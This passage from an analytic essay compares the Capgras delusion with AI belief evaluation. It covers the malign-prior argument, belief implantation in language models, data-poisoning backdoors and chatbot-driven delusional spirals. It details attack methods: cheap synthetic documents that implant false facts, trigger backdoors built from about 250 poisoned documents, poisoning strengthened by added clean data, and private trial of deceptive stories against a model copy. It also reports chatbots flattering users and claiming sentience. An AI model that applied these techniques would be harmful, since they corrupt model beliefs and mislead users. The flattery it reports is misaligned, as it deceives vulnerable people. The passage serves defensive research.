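The table applies McKay's bias to both cases. It uses McKay's prior for the impostor hypothesis. It also assumes that the malign program is 30 bits shorter than the honest one and that the system considers only those two programs.

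| | Impostor hypothesis | Malign program |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.00027 | 0.999999999 |
| Posterior without bias | 0.21 | 0.999999999 |
| Posterior with a bias of x = 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Posterior with a bias of x = 1, so that only fit matters | 0.999 | 0.5 |

The bias that produces the Capgras delusion makes the system slightly less sure of the malign program. A system could therefore pass every test for neglect of priors and still accept the false explanation.

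People think impostors are unlikely because of their experience of the world, whereas a prior based on program length doesn't reflect that experience. It favors shorter programs, so an adversary who knows the rule can look for a false explanation that a short program can express.

### Is the malign program really shorter?

Charlie Steiner made a rough comparison of the two kinds of program in 2022, expecting it to refute Christiano. There seemed to be too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple worlds to do the manipulating. Each program has to specify three things:

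| | Honest program | Malign program |
|---|---|---|
| A universe | Ours | One with simple laws and vast computing power |
| A way of reading data from it | How to read the observations of a computer or a brain | How to read an easily described place |
| Which data to read | This observer, out of all similar observers | This observer's data, out of all the data the beings have copied |

Steiner thought the two universes would take about the same number of bits, and that the malign program would do slightly better on reading the data. Most of the difference comes from the last row. If only one person in our universe ever uses Solomonoff induction, the beings can single that person out with few bits, and the malign program gets more weight. If every similar observer uses it, both programs need about the same number of bits to single out one of them, and the honest program probably gets more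 weight. The most vulnerable user would be the first person to make an important decision this way, particularly one who had never heard of the problem.

Steiner concluded that the argument works but hardly matters, because nobody has a machine that can perform Solomonoff induction. According to a commenter under Xu's post, even if every atom in the universe tested one program per shortest physically meaningful unit of time until the universe's heat death, the search would not get beyond programs of about 800 bits. Real systems search in other ways and have to favour programs that run quickly, whereas simulating a universe is extremely slow. Xu replies that limits on time and memory penalise every hypothesis, and doubts that they penalise the malign ones more.

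The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, thinks this difficulty undermines the argument. The beings can influence Solomonoff's prior, but they live inside a program, so they can't compute it any more than we can, and they can't simulate anyone who uses it. At best they could simulate people who use a practical substitute. But a practical substitute would favour fast programs, so the beings' slow universe would have almost no influence on it.

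One reply is that an adversary can manipulate a process without simulating all of it. An expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess which signals the government will trust, and can exploit the other experts' weaknesses, without simulating the government. This seems right about governments, but nostalgebraist answers that when a system refers to itself, as this one does, a small error in an approximation can change the result completely. Nobody in the exchange had shown that this wouldn't happen here.

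A reviewer of Xu's post raised a different objection, based on the guarantee. A malign program loses all its weight once it predicts a bit wrongly, so honest prediction should win with enough data, at least if the predictions don't themselves affect the world. Christiano replied that the beings need to lie only about important decisions on which nobody will get feedback. The guarantee limits the total loss from errors but not when they happen. If the honest program is a million bytes long, the limit is 8 million bits. A false prediction made at odds of a billion to one adds 30 bits to the loss, so the guarantee would allow more than 250,000 of them. But in the same exchange, Christiano agreed that the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases.

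### Would a thoughtful person believe it?

If the argument is sound, perhaps we should believe the malign program too, in which case the AI system has made no mistake. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes having held roughly this view. Solomonoff induction had seemed to Wyeth the right way to reason, so if it implied that simulators were likely to interfere, people should take that seriously.

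Wyeth partly changed position because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that the predictor is part of the world it predicts. Its data might come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust, so the honest program needs extra bits to specify a sensor attached to something that makes decisions. The malign program doesn't need most of those bits, because the beings would only try to influence decision-makers. A person already knows that they are a thinking creature in a physical world, so they have no reason to prefer a hypothesis because it explains that fact. Wyeth compares the mistake to arguing that God must exist because being conscious, rather than a rock, is so unlikely.

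Even so, Wyeth guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. For it to be malign, the beings' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early and have a great deal of spare computing power. The beings would also have to care very much about influencing other universes. Their hypothesis also loses probability the longer nobody interferes.

In the comments under Xu's post, a reader asked whether Kosoy would believe the simulators' story after thinking about it long enough. If not, the reader suggested, an intelligent AI system wouldn't believe it either. Kosoy answered that it depends on who is doing the thinking. A "Holy One" has some reason to suspect that simulators are interested in him, but a milkmaid doesn't, because nobody would bother to target her. An AI system with an important decision to make may be in the Holy One's position while its users are in the milkmaid's,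 so they could disagree even if they see the same world and reason equally well.

The Capgras patient who said he would find his own story extremely hard to believe from somebody else was also judging it from another person's point of view. An AI system could similarly ask what a different observer in the same world would conclude. Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is meant to build in this check by describing the world without privileging any observer, which makes bridge rules unnecessary. Kosoy conjectured that two such reasoners in the same universe would reach the same beliefs, but had not proved it. Christiano thought that eliminating bridge rules would remove one of the malign program's advantages but leave others, including the beings' ability to concentrate on important decisions.

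The reader preferred to train the system not to rethink its whole picture of the world because of arguments like these. Kosoy thought this might be possible but wouldn't be easy. The training would give the system an artificial version of the filter Parrott describes, with the same drawback, since the system could not accept the conclusion of such an argument even if it were true.

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, shows that the problem doesn't depend on program lengths. People ask an honest and extremely intelligent AI system whether their president will be happier in ten years if they fight an alien civilisation or give in to its demands. By any normal calculation they should fight. But the system reasons that simulating this moment takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulated versions for every real one, and the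 system itself is probably in a simulation. The simulators would want to influence real systems that reason this way. They probably have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and can make the simulated president regret fighting. The system therefore predicts that giving in will turn out better.

Matolcsi blames this partly on the system and the people who rely on it having different probabilities of being simulated. But Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was asking for a probability without considering the stakes. Suppose there are a million simulations for each real case, but the real decision matters a billion times as much as a simulated one. The system is right to think it is almost certainly in a simulation, yet the real case should count a thousand times as much as all the simulations together when people decide what to do. Matolcsi claims to be probably in a simulation, but in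 everyday life still bets more or less as if the world were real. This approach may protect people willing to weigh the stakes, but it doesn't help someone who only wants an accurate prediction.

### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

A system that can't reject a false hypothesis may still be able to avoid acting on it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system that learns to imitate a human demonstrator and asks for help when its leading hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves disagree.

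At every step, the imitator ranks its models by posterior probability. It keeps a model if the model's probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. The imitator then takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with whatever probability is left over.

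Suppose three models remain and the demonstrator can either refuse a request or approve it. Two honest models assign refusal probabilities of 90% and 80%, while a malign one assigns it 1%. The lowest probabilities are 1% for refusing and 10% for approving, which add up to 11%, so the imitator asks the demonstrator the other 89% of the time. If the malign model's probabilities had been close to the others', the imitator would usually have acted without asking.

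As long as the true model is among those it keeps, the imitator is never more likely to take a given action on its own than the demonstrator would be. A malign model can therefore make it ask a question but can't make it do something the demonstrator would never do. The answers also count as evidence, so models that predict badly lose probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions become rarer over time, and that events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper, presents the method as a way to limit mesa-optimizers, parts of a learned system that pursue goals of their own.

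Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent's taste, and clients would leave if the recommendations were clearly wrong. No client left in 20 runs of 32,768 steps, but none of these runs included deceptive models. Clients wanted a recommendation at three steps in eight, and the imitator asked a question at about 4% of those steps, an average of 487 questions per run.

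The imitator's protection against a malign program depends heavily on α, which was 10^−14 in the restaurant example. If a single malign model were 30 bits shorter than the true model, the true model would have about a billionth of the malign model's probability, and the imitator would still keep the true model. If the malign model were 50 bits shorter, the true model would fall below the threshold and the protection would disappear. Designers can make α smaller, but then more models have to agree before the imitator acts. In the worst case, a billion malign models, each as probable as the true one, could disagree one at a time, and the imitator would have to ask a billion questions.

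The rule resembles the bizarreness detector that Nie proposes, because it makes the system stop and check without first deciding which hypothesis is true. A man who was 91% sure that his wife was a stranger could follow the same rule. He could make her tea, which would be reasonable on either hypothesis, but would have to ask someone else before calling the police. However, Capgras patients get plenty of advice and disbelieve it, whereas the imitator treats the demonstrator's choice as correct by definition.

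The method is therefore only as reliable as the demonstrator. If an adversary plants evidence that also deceives the demonstrator, every accurate model of the demonstrator will predict the mistaken action, and the imitator will take it without asking.

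## Tests of belief evaluation in planning agents and language models

The imitator in the restaurant example asks a person for help when its hypotheses disagree. A machine might instead learn which ideas to reject. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) describes a component that does this for planning agents, an idea taken from clinical work on delusions. The paper cites a 2009 article by Kiran and Chaudhury for the view that the brain forms beliefs with one system and evaluates them with another. One-factor theorists would dispute this view. But such a component could help a machine even if the brain has nothing like it, so its success is not evidence for the two-factor theory.

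### Rejecting impossible targets

Many planning agents use a learned model, called a generator, to propose targets, which are situations the agent might try to bring about. The agent estimates how much reward each target would lead to and pursues the one with the highest estimate. Generators sometimes propose situations that cannot occur, but many planners assume that every proposed target is reachable. Zhao's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, defines delusions as obviously false ideas that an agent cannot reject.

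The main test was a simple computer game on a grid. The agent has to collect a sword and a shield and then reach a monster, which earns the reward. Stepping into lava ends the game, and so does approaching the monster without both items. The agent cannot drop an item once it has picked it up. Targets in this game are of three kinds:

| Kind of target | Example | Training data that teaches the evaluator about it |
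|---|---|---|
| Reachable | A free square nearby | Other positions from the same game |
| Permanently impossible | A grid with no agent on it | Proposals from the agent's own generator |
| Temporarily impossible | Having no sword, when the agent already has one | Positions from other attempts at the same task |

Temporarily impossible targets are easy to overlook because they are possible at other times. For example, having no sword is normal at the start of the game but impossible later.

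The evaluator estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach a target. After each move, it updates the estimate by the rule

steps from here ← 1 + steps from the next position

The number of steps from the next position is 0 if that position matches the target, and infinite if the game has ended without reaching it. If a target is three moves away, the evaluator first learns that the position just before the target is one step away, then that the position before that is two steps away, and finally that the start is three steps away. If the target is impossible, no position ever matches it, so each update adds another step and the estimate climbs towards infinity.

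The evaluator outputs 16 probabilities. The first is for reaching the target in exactly one step, the second for two steps, and so on, while the last covers anything longer, including never reaching it. A planner that looks only one step ahead can use the first probability, and one that looks further ahead can add up several. The evaluator cannot distinguish a target 20 steps away from an impossible one unless its designers extend its range.

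Zhao and colleagues point out that an evaluator can have delusions of its own if it learns from the wrong data. A common training method, hindsight relabelling, takes a position that the agent happened to reach and treats it afterwards as if it had been the target. This yields more training data from each attempt at a task, but every target in the data is then one that the agent did reach, so the evaluator never learns to recognise an impossible target. They therefore take only half of the targets from the same attempt, with a quarter from the generator and a quarter from other attempts at the same task. For example, the agent may have picked up the sword first in one attempt and the shield first in another. When a sword-only position from the first attempt is paired with a shield-only target from the second, the evaluator can learn that the agent cannot get from one to the other, without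 anyone labelling the target as impossible.

The agents trained for 1.5 million moves on 50 versions of the game, each on a 12-by-12 grid. The researchers then tested them on new versions with more or less lava, and repeated the whole experiment 20 times. About 3% of the generator's proposals were permanently impossible and about 5% temporarily impossible. With the evaluator attached, a planner called Skipper made smaller errors about both kinds of impossible proposal, chose them less often and did better in the new games. Zhao and colleagues plot these improvements as curves without giving percentages, so their size is hard to judge.

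Even a small share of impossible targets can ruin many plans that have several stages. If 8% of targets are impossible, a plan made of three randomly chosen targets has a 22% chance of including at least one. The planner LEAP probably does worse than this, because it repeatedly refines a population of 512 candidate plans and favours those that look shortest, and a route through an impossible position can look shorter than any real route. LEAP failed so often on the 12-by-12 grid that the researchers moved it to a smaller one. The evaluator also helped on the smaller grid, and it helped LEAP more in a second game where the agent starts with both items and no target is temporarily impossible.

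The evaluator also improved Dyna, an agent that learns partly from imagined moves. Dyna discarded an imagined move if the evaluator estimated less than a 5% chance of reaching the imagined position in one step. The best training data depended on both the game and the planner. In the sword-and-shield game, Skipper did best when the extra targets came from other attempts, and LEAP did best when they came from the generator. Zhao and colleagues also adapted the evaluator to DreamerV2, a more modern agent that can play Atari games, but did not report results because they lacked the computing power.

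Nobody tried to deceive the agent in any of the eight experiments. All the impossible targets came from its own generator, and the evaluator had trained on proposals from that same generator. An adversary could propose targets that the generator never would, or practise against the evaluator until one got through. The evaluator also has an easier task than someone judging an impostor hypothesis, because it only has to estimate whether the agent can reach a target. The agent's own moves provide good evidence of this, and an outsider would find that evidence hard to fake. A reasoner often can't check so directly whether an explanation is true.

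### Implanting false facts in a language model

Language models do not usually have a separate evaluator, but their training might still make them resist implausible claims. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* by trying to make models believe 24 false facts, to find out whether developers could control a model's beliefs for safety purposes. An adversary could use the same methods to promote an explanation.

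The researchers compared three methods, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the first, they stated the false fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The second, AlphaEdit, changes the parameters that link a subject to a fact about it. In the third, they had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They trained the model being tested further on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

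It is debatable whether a language model believes anything, so Slocum and colleagues measured "belief depth" in three ways. First, they checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks. A model that believes cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven. Second, they checked whether the belief persisted when challenged, such as in a four-turn debate with another model. Third, they used probes, which are simple classifiers meant to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity.

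Editing the parameters worked badly on every measure. Models used facts from the prompt in related tasks but often abandoned them under pressure. Training on documents worked best, though the result depended on how plausible the fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Survived challenge, and the strictest probe missed every one |
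| Earlier event that could have happened | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Survived challenge, and the strictest probe missed three of five |
| Technical claim that sounds right | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived challenge, but the strictest probe caught it |
| Claim that contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way, and differed from genuine knowledge inside the model |

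The researchers gave the strictest probe an advantage that a defender would not normally have. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, added 20 facts the model already knew to the set, and trained the probe on 59 of the 60 before testing it on the remaining one. The probe still could not pick out the most plausible falsehoods. Even when a probe does separate two groups of statements, the model may not disbelieve either group. This probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents used words such as "surprising" unusually often.

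These results suggest that language models have something like a prior. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted how well the training would work, accounting for roughly 60% of the variation on most measures. The model's 1-to-10 rating of the fact's plausibility was a weaker predictor, so a model's rating of a claim may be a poor guide to how well it will resist training on it.

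The prior gives little protection against an adversary who can choose what to promote. It does not block a false report about a golfer's career, and such reports are probably more useful to an adversary than false laws of physics. The resistance to implausible facts was also incomplete. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Like the Capgras patient who would have doubted his own story if somebody else had told it, the model could still recognise the claim as implausible, but only when asked certain questions.

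More thinking did not help much. Slocum and colleagues had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, check its answers for contradictions before replying, using up to 1,200 tokens (mostly words or parts of words). While reasoning, it switched between the implanted belief and the truth at most 10% of the time. These switches were usually towards the truth on the absurd facts and away from it on the plausible ones. Larger models held the implanted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones. The tested models are well behind the best models of late 2026, but the results give no sign that greater ability alone would solve the problem.

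The researchers controlled all of this extra training, and half of the documents supported the false fact. An outsider who planted documents on the web would have much less control. But only 2,000 to 10,000 documents were needed to instill the more plausible false facts, and writing all 40,000 cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model.

For the plausible facts, a small set of documents shown many times worked about as well as a large set shown once. For one absurd fact, replacing 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones lowered the rate of belief from 80% to 50%. A careful reasoner would give a repeated document no extra weight, since it adds no evidence. Training on repeated documents therefore has an effect like the double counting in circular inference, at least for claims that are already fairly plausible.

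### Documents that say they are false

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents that each began with a notice stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice called it a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The notices reduced belief only in the absurd facts, whereas a person will normally discount a document labelled as a fabrication. When asked directly, the model could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still changed its beliefs about more plausible matters.

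*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in a purer form. Models trained on documents that flagged a claim as false came to believe the claim. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when the documents repeated the denial many times, and when they were presented as fiction or as coming from a debunked conspiracy website. One false claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres gold medal in 2024. When a user who could run the distance in 12 seconds asked who would win if they raced Sheeran, the models answered that Sheeran would win by a huge margin. Even when the documents added the correct fact, such as that Noah Lyles had won, the average belief rate across six claims was 39.9%.

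The warnings worked less well on the Sheeran claim than on the absurd facts in the earlier study, even though the Sheeran claim also seems absurd. Perhaps this is because few other facts depend on who won a particular race, whereas a different law of gravity would conflict with most of physics. If so, a model may be more sensitive to how much a claim conflicts with its other knowledge than to how silly the claim would sound to a person.

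The apparent authority of a source made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the models believed the facts to about the same extent in each case. Replacing the technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some measures, but also made the documents vaguer.

This gap is serious because checking the speaker is the only form of screening aimed specifically at deception. Training makes a model better at predicting its documents, whether or not their author is trustworthy. A label at the top changes what the model should expect from such documents, but the sentences below it still repeat the claim. The exception also fits this explanation. When the researchers trained the model on conversations in which it was told to pretend the fact was true, it did not believe the fact afterwards.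 They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

Models can resist claims in a prompt more easily than claims in their training data, but that could change. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to train models to treat any false fact in a marked part of the prompt as if they had learned it in training. On some tests, the results came close to those of training on documents separately for each fact, but on others they fell short. The rate of belief kept rising as the researchers trained on more facts. The method was meant to speed up safety research by replacing a separate round of training for each fact with a single round. But it also suggests that someone able to train a model could weaken its resistance to a whole class of claims at once.

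### Changed behaviour and changed belief

An attacker may also plant documents to change a model's behavior without changing its beliefs about the world. One example is a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch on data that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally.

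The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to attack. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also largely determined whether a trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

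The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger. A model that does this has not accepted a false explanation, and questions about related facts would not reveal one, so the attack does not show that 250 documents can change what a model believes. Implanting plausible facts took Slocum and colleagues roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, between two and twelve times as much text as the gibberish attack. The comparison is loose because Slocum and colleagues retrained finished models, whereas Souly and colleagues trained new ones. Still, changing a belief probably takes more evidence than attaching an odd response to an odd phrase, since a belief has to fit with what else the model has learned.

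Clean data can make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else.

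| Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Effect of the trigger before and after adding clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to answer in German | Lists from the same model without that instruction | 0% to 72% of answers in German |
| Bird names no longer in use | Bird names still in use | 8% to 72% of answers in a 19th-century persona |
| Cheating on tasks, with a prompt that asks for it | Honest answers under a normal prompt | 7% to 16% of answers misaligned |
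| Handwritten digits with a white patch, labelled 7 | The same digits without the patch, labelled correctly | 10% to 61% of other patched digits read as 7 |

In the third row, the researchers replaced some poisoned examples with clean ones and kept the total the same. In the other rows, they added clean examples to a fixed set.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could be responsible for the trait. Training on these examples alone tends to link the trait to the task, so the trait does not show up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which rules out the task hypothesis and leaves the name as the better explanation.

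This is a problem for any evaluator that judges one item at a time. Neither set of lists looks suspicious, and the poisoned set does no visible harm when tested separately. An adversary could similarly supply several reports that are each harmless, or even true, but together lead a reasoner to a false conclusion. An evaluator would have to consider what the reports imply in combination, which takes much more work than checking each one.

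The bird names are an intermediate case between behaviour and belief. A model that answers like someone from the 19th century may also give out-of-date facts, but it could be playing a role. Clarke and colleagues measured how often the persona appeared, not whether the model would defend those facts in an argument or use them in a calculation. The tests of belief depth could help to show whether the model believes what it says, both here and in any poisoning attack that makes a model state something false.

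### Does the speaker have a reason to mislead?

A model may be able to judge a speaker in conversation even if training on documents does not take the author into account. Researchers have begun to test this using the idea of epistemic vigilance from research on people. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) distinguishes a speaker's general intentions from any incentive to deceive on the particular occasion. *Under the Influence* (2026) applies epistemic vigilance to agents that carry out tasks while someone tries to influence them. It also cites evidence that people use advice much like a Bayesian reasoner who works out what the adviser wants.

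Such tests need to include honest speakers as well as dishonest ones. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), which measures vigilance in agents under pressure from users, names both possibilities in its title. Suppose users dispute 100 of a model's answers. They are right in 60 cases and trying to mislead the model in the other 40. These numbers and the three models below are invented.

| Model | Accepts corrections | Resists manipulation | Right in total |
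|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 40 |
| Always changes its answer | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 |
| Partly tells them apart | 42 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 74 |

Resistance to persuasion is useful only to a model whose beliefs are already accurate. The stubborn model would rank first on a test that consisted only of manipulation, although it does worst overall. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained argued back in debate and cited details from the invented documents, so they would also look admirably firm to anyone who did not know that their beliefs were false.

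### Rejecting things that are true

Screening by plausibility also leads models to reject surprising true facts, as Slocum and colleagues found by accident. They took newsworthy events from after the model's training data ended, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false versions in which the events had not happened. The original model, which had learned nothing about either version, often chose the false one because it was less surprising. When asked open-ended questions, it declined to answer about half the time, saying the event was too recent for it to know about. A system that screens hypotheses should be able to decline in this way, which is better than denying the event.

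The current date raises the same difficulty. A model's training documents all come from before a cutoff, and people use the model for months or years afterwards. If it infers the present date from those documents, it will assign a low probability to the true date and to any news that depends on it. A user who gives the right date and supplies articles to prove it looks rather like someone promoting an explanation, since all the evidence comes from one party. The model could check a clock or a news source that the user doesn't control. It could also reason that it is probably in use well after its training ended, which would correct its prior about the date.

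The planning agents can also make this error. Zhao and colleagues note that an evaluator may wrongly judge a reachable target to be impossible, and the agent may then turn to a riskier one. Suppose an evaluator rejects 95% of impossible targets and, by mistake, 5% of reachable ones. If 8% of targets are impossible, as in the sword-and-shield game, the evaluator would correctly reject 76 of 1,000 proposals and mistakenly reject 46. If only one proposal in 1,000 were impossible, about 98% of the rejections would be mistakes.

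Promoted explanations may usually be about that rare for many AI systems. Mistaken rejections do little harm in a planner because its generator will soon propose another target. When a language model rejects a true report, nothing replaces the report, and the user gets a wrong answer. If attacks are rare, then, it would often be better to look for independent evidence about a suspicious claim than to reject it outright.

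## Where the comparison between people and AI systems fails

In an ordinary Capgras case, nobody picked the impostor hypothesis to be hard for the patient to reject, and nobody will replace it with a more convincing one if he rejects it. The hypothesis may come back every time he sees his wife, but it will be the same one.

An adversary can try a different false explanation each time. If an evaluator rejects 999 of every 1,000 false explanations and each attempt is independent, an adversary who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it, and one who makes 5,000 has a 99% chance. A person who screened hypotheses this well would seem healthy. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that a model with enough attempts could write harmful training data that passed a safety screen.

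People also face adversaries, and Sperber and colleagues think vigilance exists because speakers have their own interests. But a swindler who tries a thousand stories on one person soon loses all credibility, whereas an attacker with a copy of an AI system can try them on the copy in private, then use only the one that worked. Developers can make this harder by keeping the evaluator secret, limiting attempts and treating a run of near misses as a warning, though none of this helps much once they have published the model. A better defence is to require evidence from a source the attacker doesn't control, because finding a story that the evaluator accepts doesn't make an independent witness confirm it.

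### Healthy people under sustained persuasion

Even if brain damage shows that people need belief evaluation, it doesn't show that undamaged belief evaluation works well under difficult conditions. Thousands of people with no known impairment believe that aliens abducted them, and more recently others have formed implausible beliefs through conversations with chatbots.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 codes for what users and chatbots said, and used another language model to apply them to every message. Users expressed delusional ideas in 15.5% of their messages. Nine logs involved pseudoscientific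 theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved the idea that AI is sentient. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied sentience in 21.2%.

We can't infer from these figures how often such conversations occur. The participants came from a survey about harmful chatbots, a support group and journalists' referrals, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The researchers had no official diagnoses, so some participants may already have been ill. They also had no comparison group of people who stayed well despite equally flattering chatbots. The coding was imperfect too, since the model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters on about 78% of the messages they checked.

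It is possible that these users would have developed the same beliefs without a chatbot. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for evidence in the order of the messages, using logs from 19 people recruited in much the same way. Their model assumes that each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and that this influence fades as

influence after t turns = β × e^(−λt)

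where β is the initial strength and λ is the rate of fading. They measured influence in log-odds, on which scale an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
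| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the logs significantly worse. This favours the view that chatbots contribute to the delusions but doesn't prove it, because something outside the conversation could affect both the user and the chatbot. An experiment that deliberately prolonged a person's delusion would be unethical.

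On average, a chatbot's earlier delusional messages tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional. The input for each reply includes the chatbot's own earlier claims. Reusing those claims resembles the double counting in circular inference, although the chatbot may just be staying in character.

Newer models are not reliably better than older ones at avoiding such messages. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 harmed users and had various models write the next reply at each point. In the original logs, 86.2% of the replies they scored for delusional content showed it, partly because they had picked out harmful passages. Every model they tested had a lower rate, but the rates did not fall steadily with each release. GPT-4o produced delusional content in 50.3% of cases when the researchers ran it again, compared with 32.3%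 for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced it in 64.1%. Adding 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how much delusional content those messages contained. A short test may therefore make a model look more resistant than it would be after weeks of conversation. The researchers also note that they tested models without the memory features that some chatbots use to carry information between conversations.

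Randomised experiments don't select people because they were harmed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned each to a model that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. Participants rated the model's arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory.

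A rise in belief from the mid-fifties to just under 70 is far from a delusion, and it was easy to reverse. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Capgras patients can hear corrections for months and keep their belief. Ordinary belief evaluation may therefore be poor at preventing false beliefs but fairly good at removing them once an honest source is available, and patients may have lost the ability to remove them. If so, clinical research is a better guide to how an AI system could recover from a false explanation than to how it could avoid accepting one. However, the corrections in this experiment came immediately, and an adversary would try to prevent them.

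### An ideal reasoner and a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether better reasoning would have protected the people in these studies. It simulates a user who follows Bayes' theorem exactly. The user starts with even odds that vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the simulation they are safe. Each conversation has 100 rounds, and each round has four steps.

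1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot privately sees two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true hypothesis and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With a probability that the researchers set, it flatters the user by reporting whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent something. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
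4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of the false hypothesis once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of flattery. The simulated user almost never became 99% sure of the false hypothesis when the chatbot was impartial, but she did in half the conversations when it always flattered her. Whether she did depended on which opinion she happened to express first. Flattery in one reply in ten raised the rate significantly. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that real models flatter users 50–70% of the time.

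Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduced the problem but did not remove it. Only 40% of the facts support the false opinion, but when the user states that opinion, a chatbot that always flatters will report a supporting fact if either of the two facts is one. She therefore hears support for the false opinion 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²).

Warning the user also helped. In another version, she knew the chatbot might flatter her and estimated how often it did so from its replies. She became certain of something false much less often, but when 10% to 50% of replies were flattering, this still happened more often than with an impartial chatbot. More frequent flattery was easier for her to detect. A chatbot that selected true facts misled the warned user more often than one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to notice.

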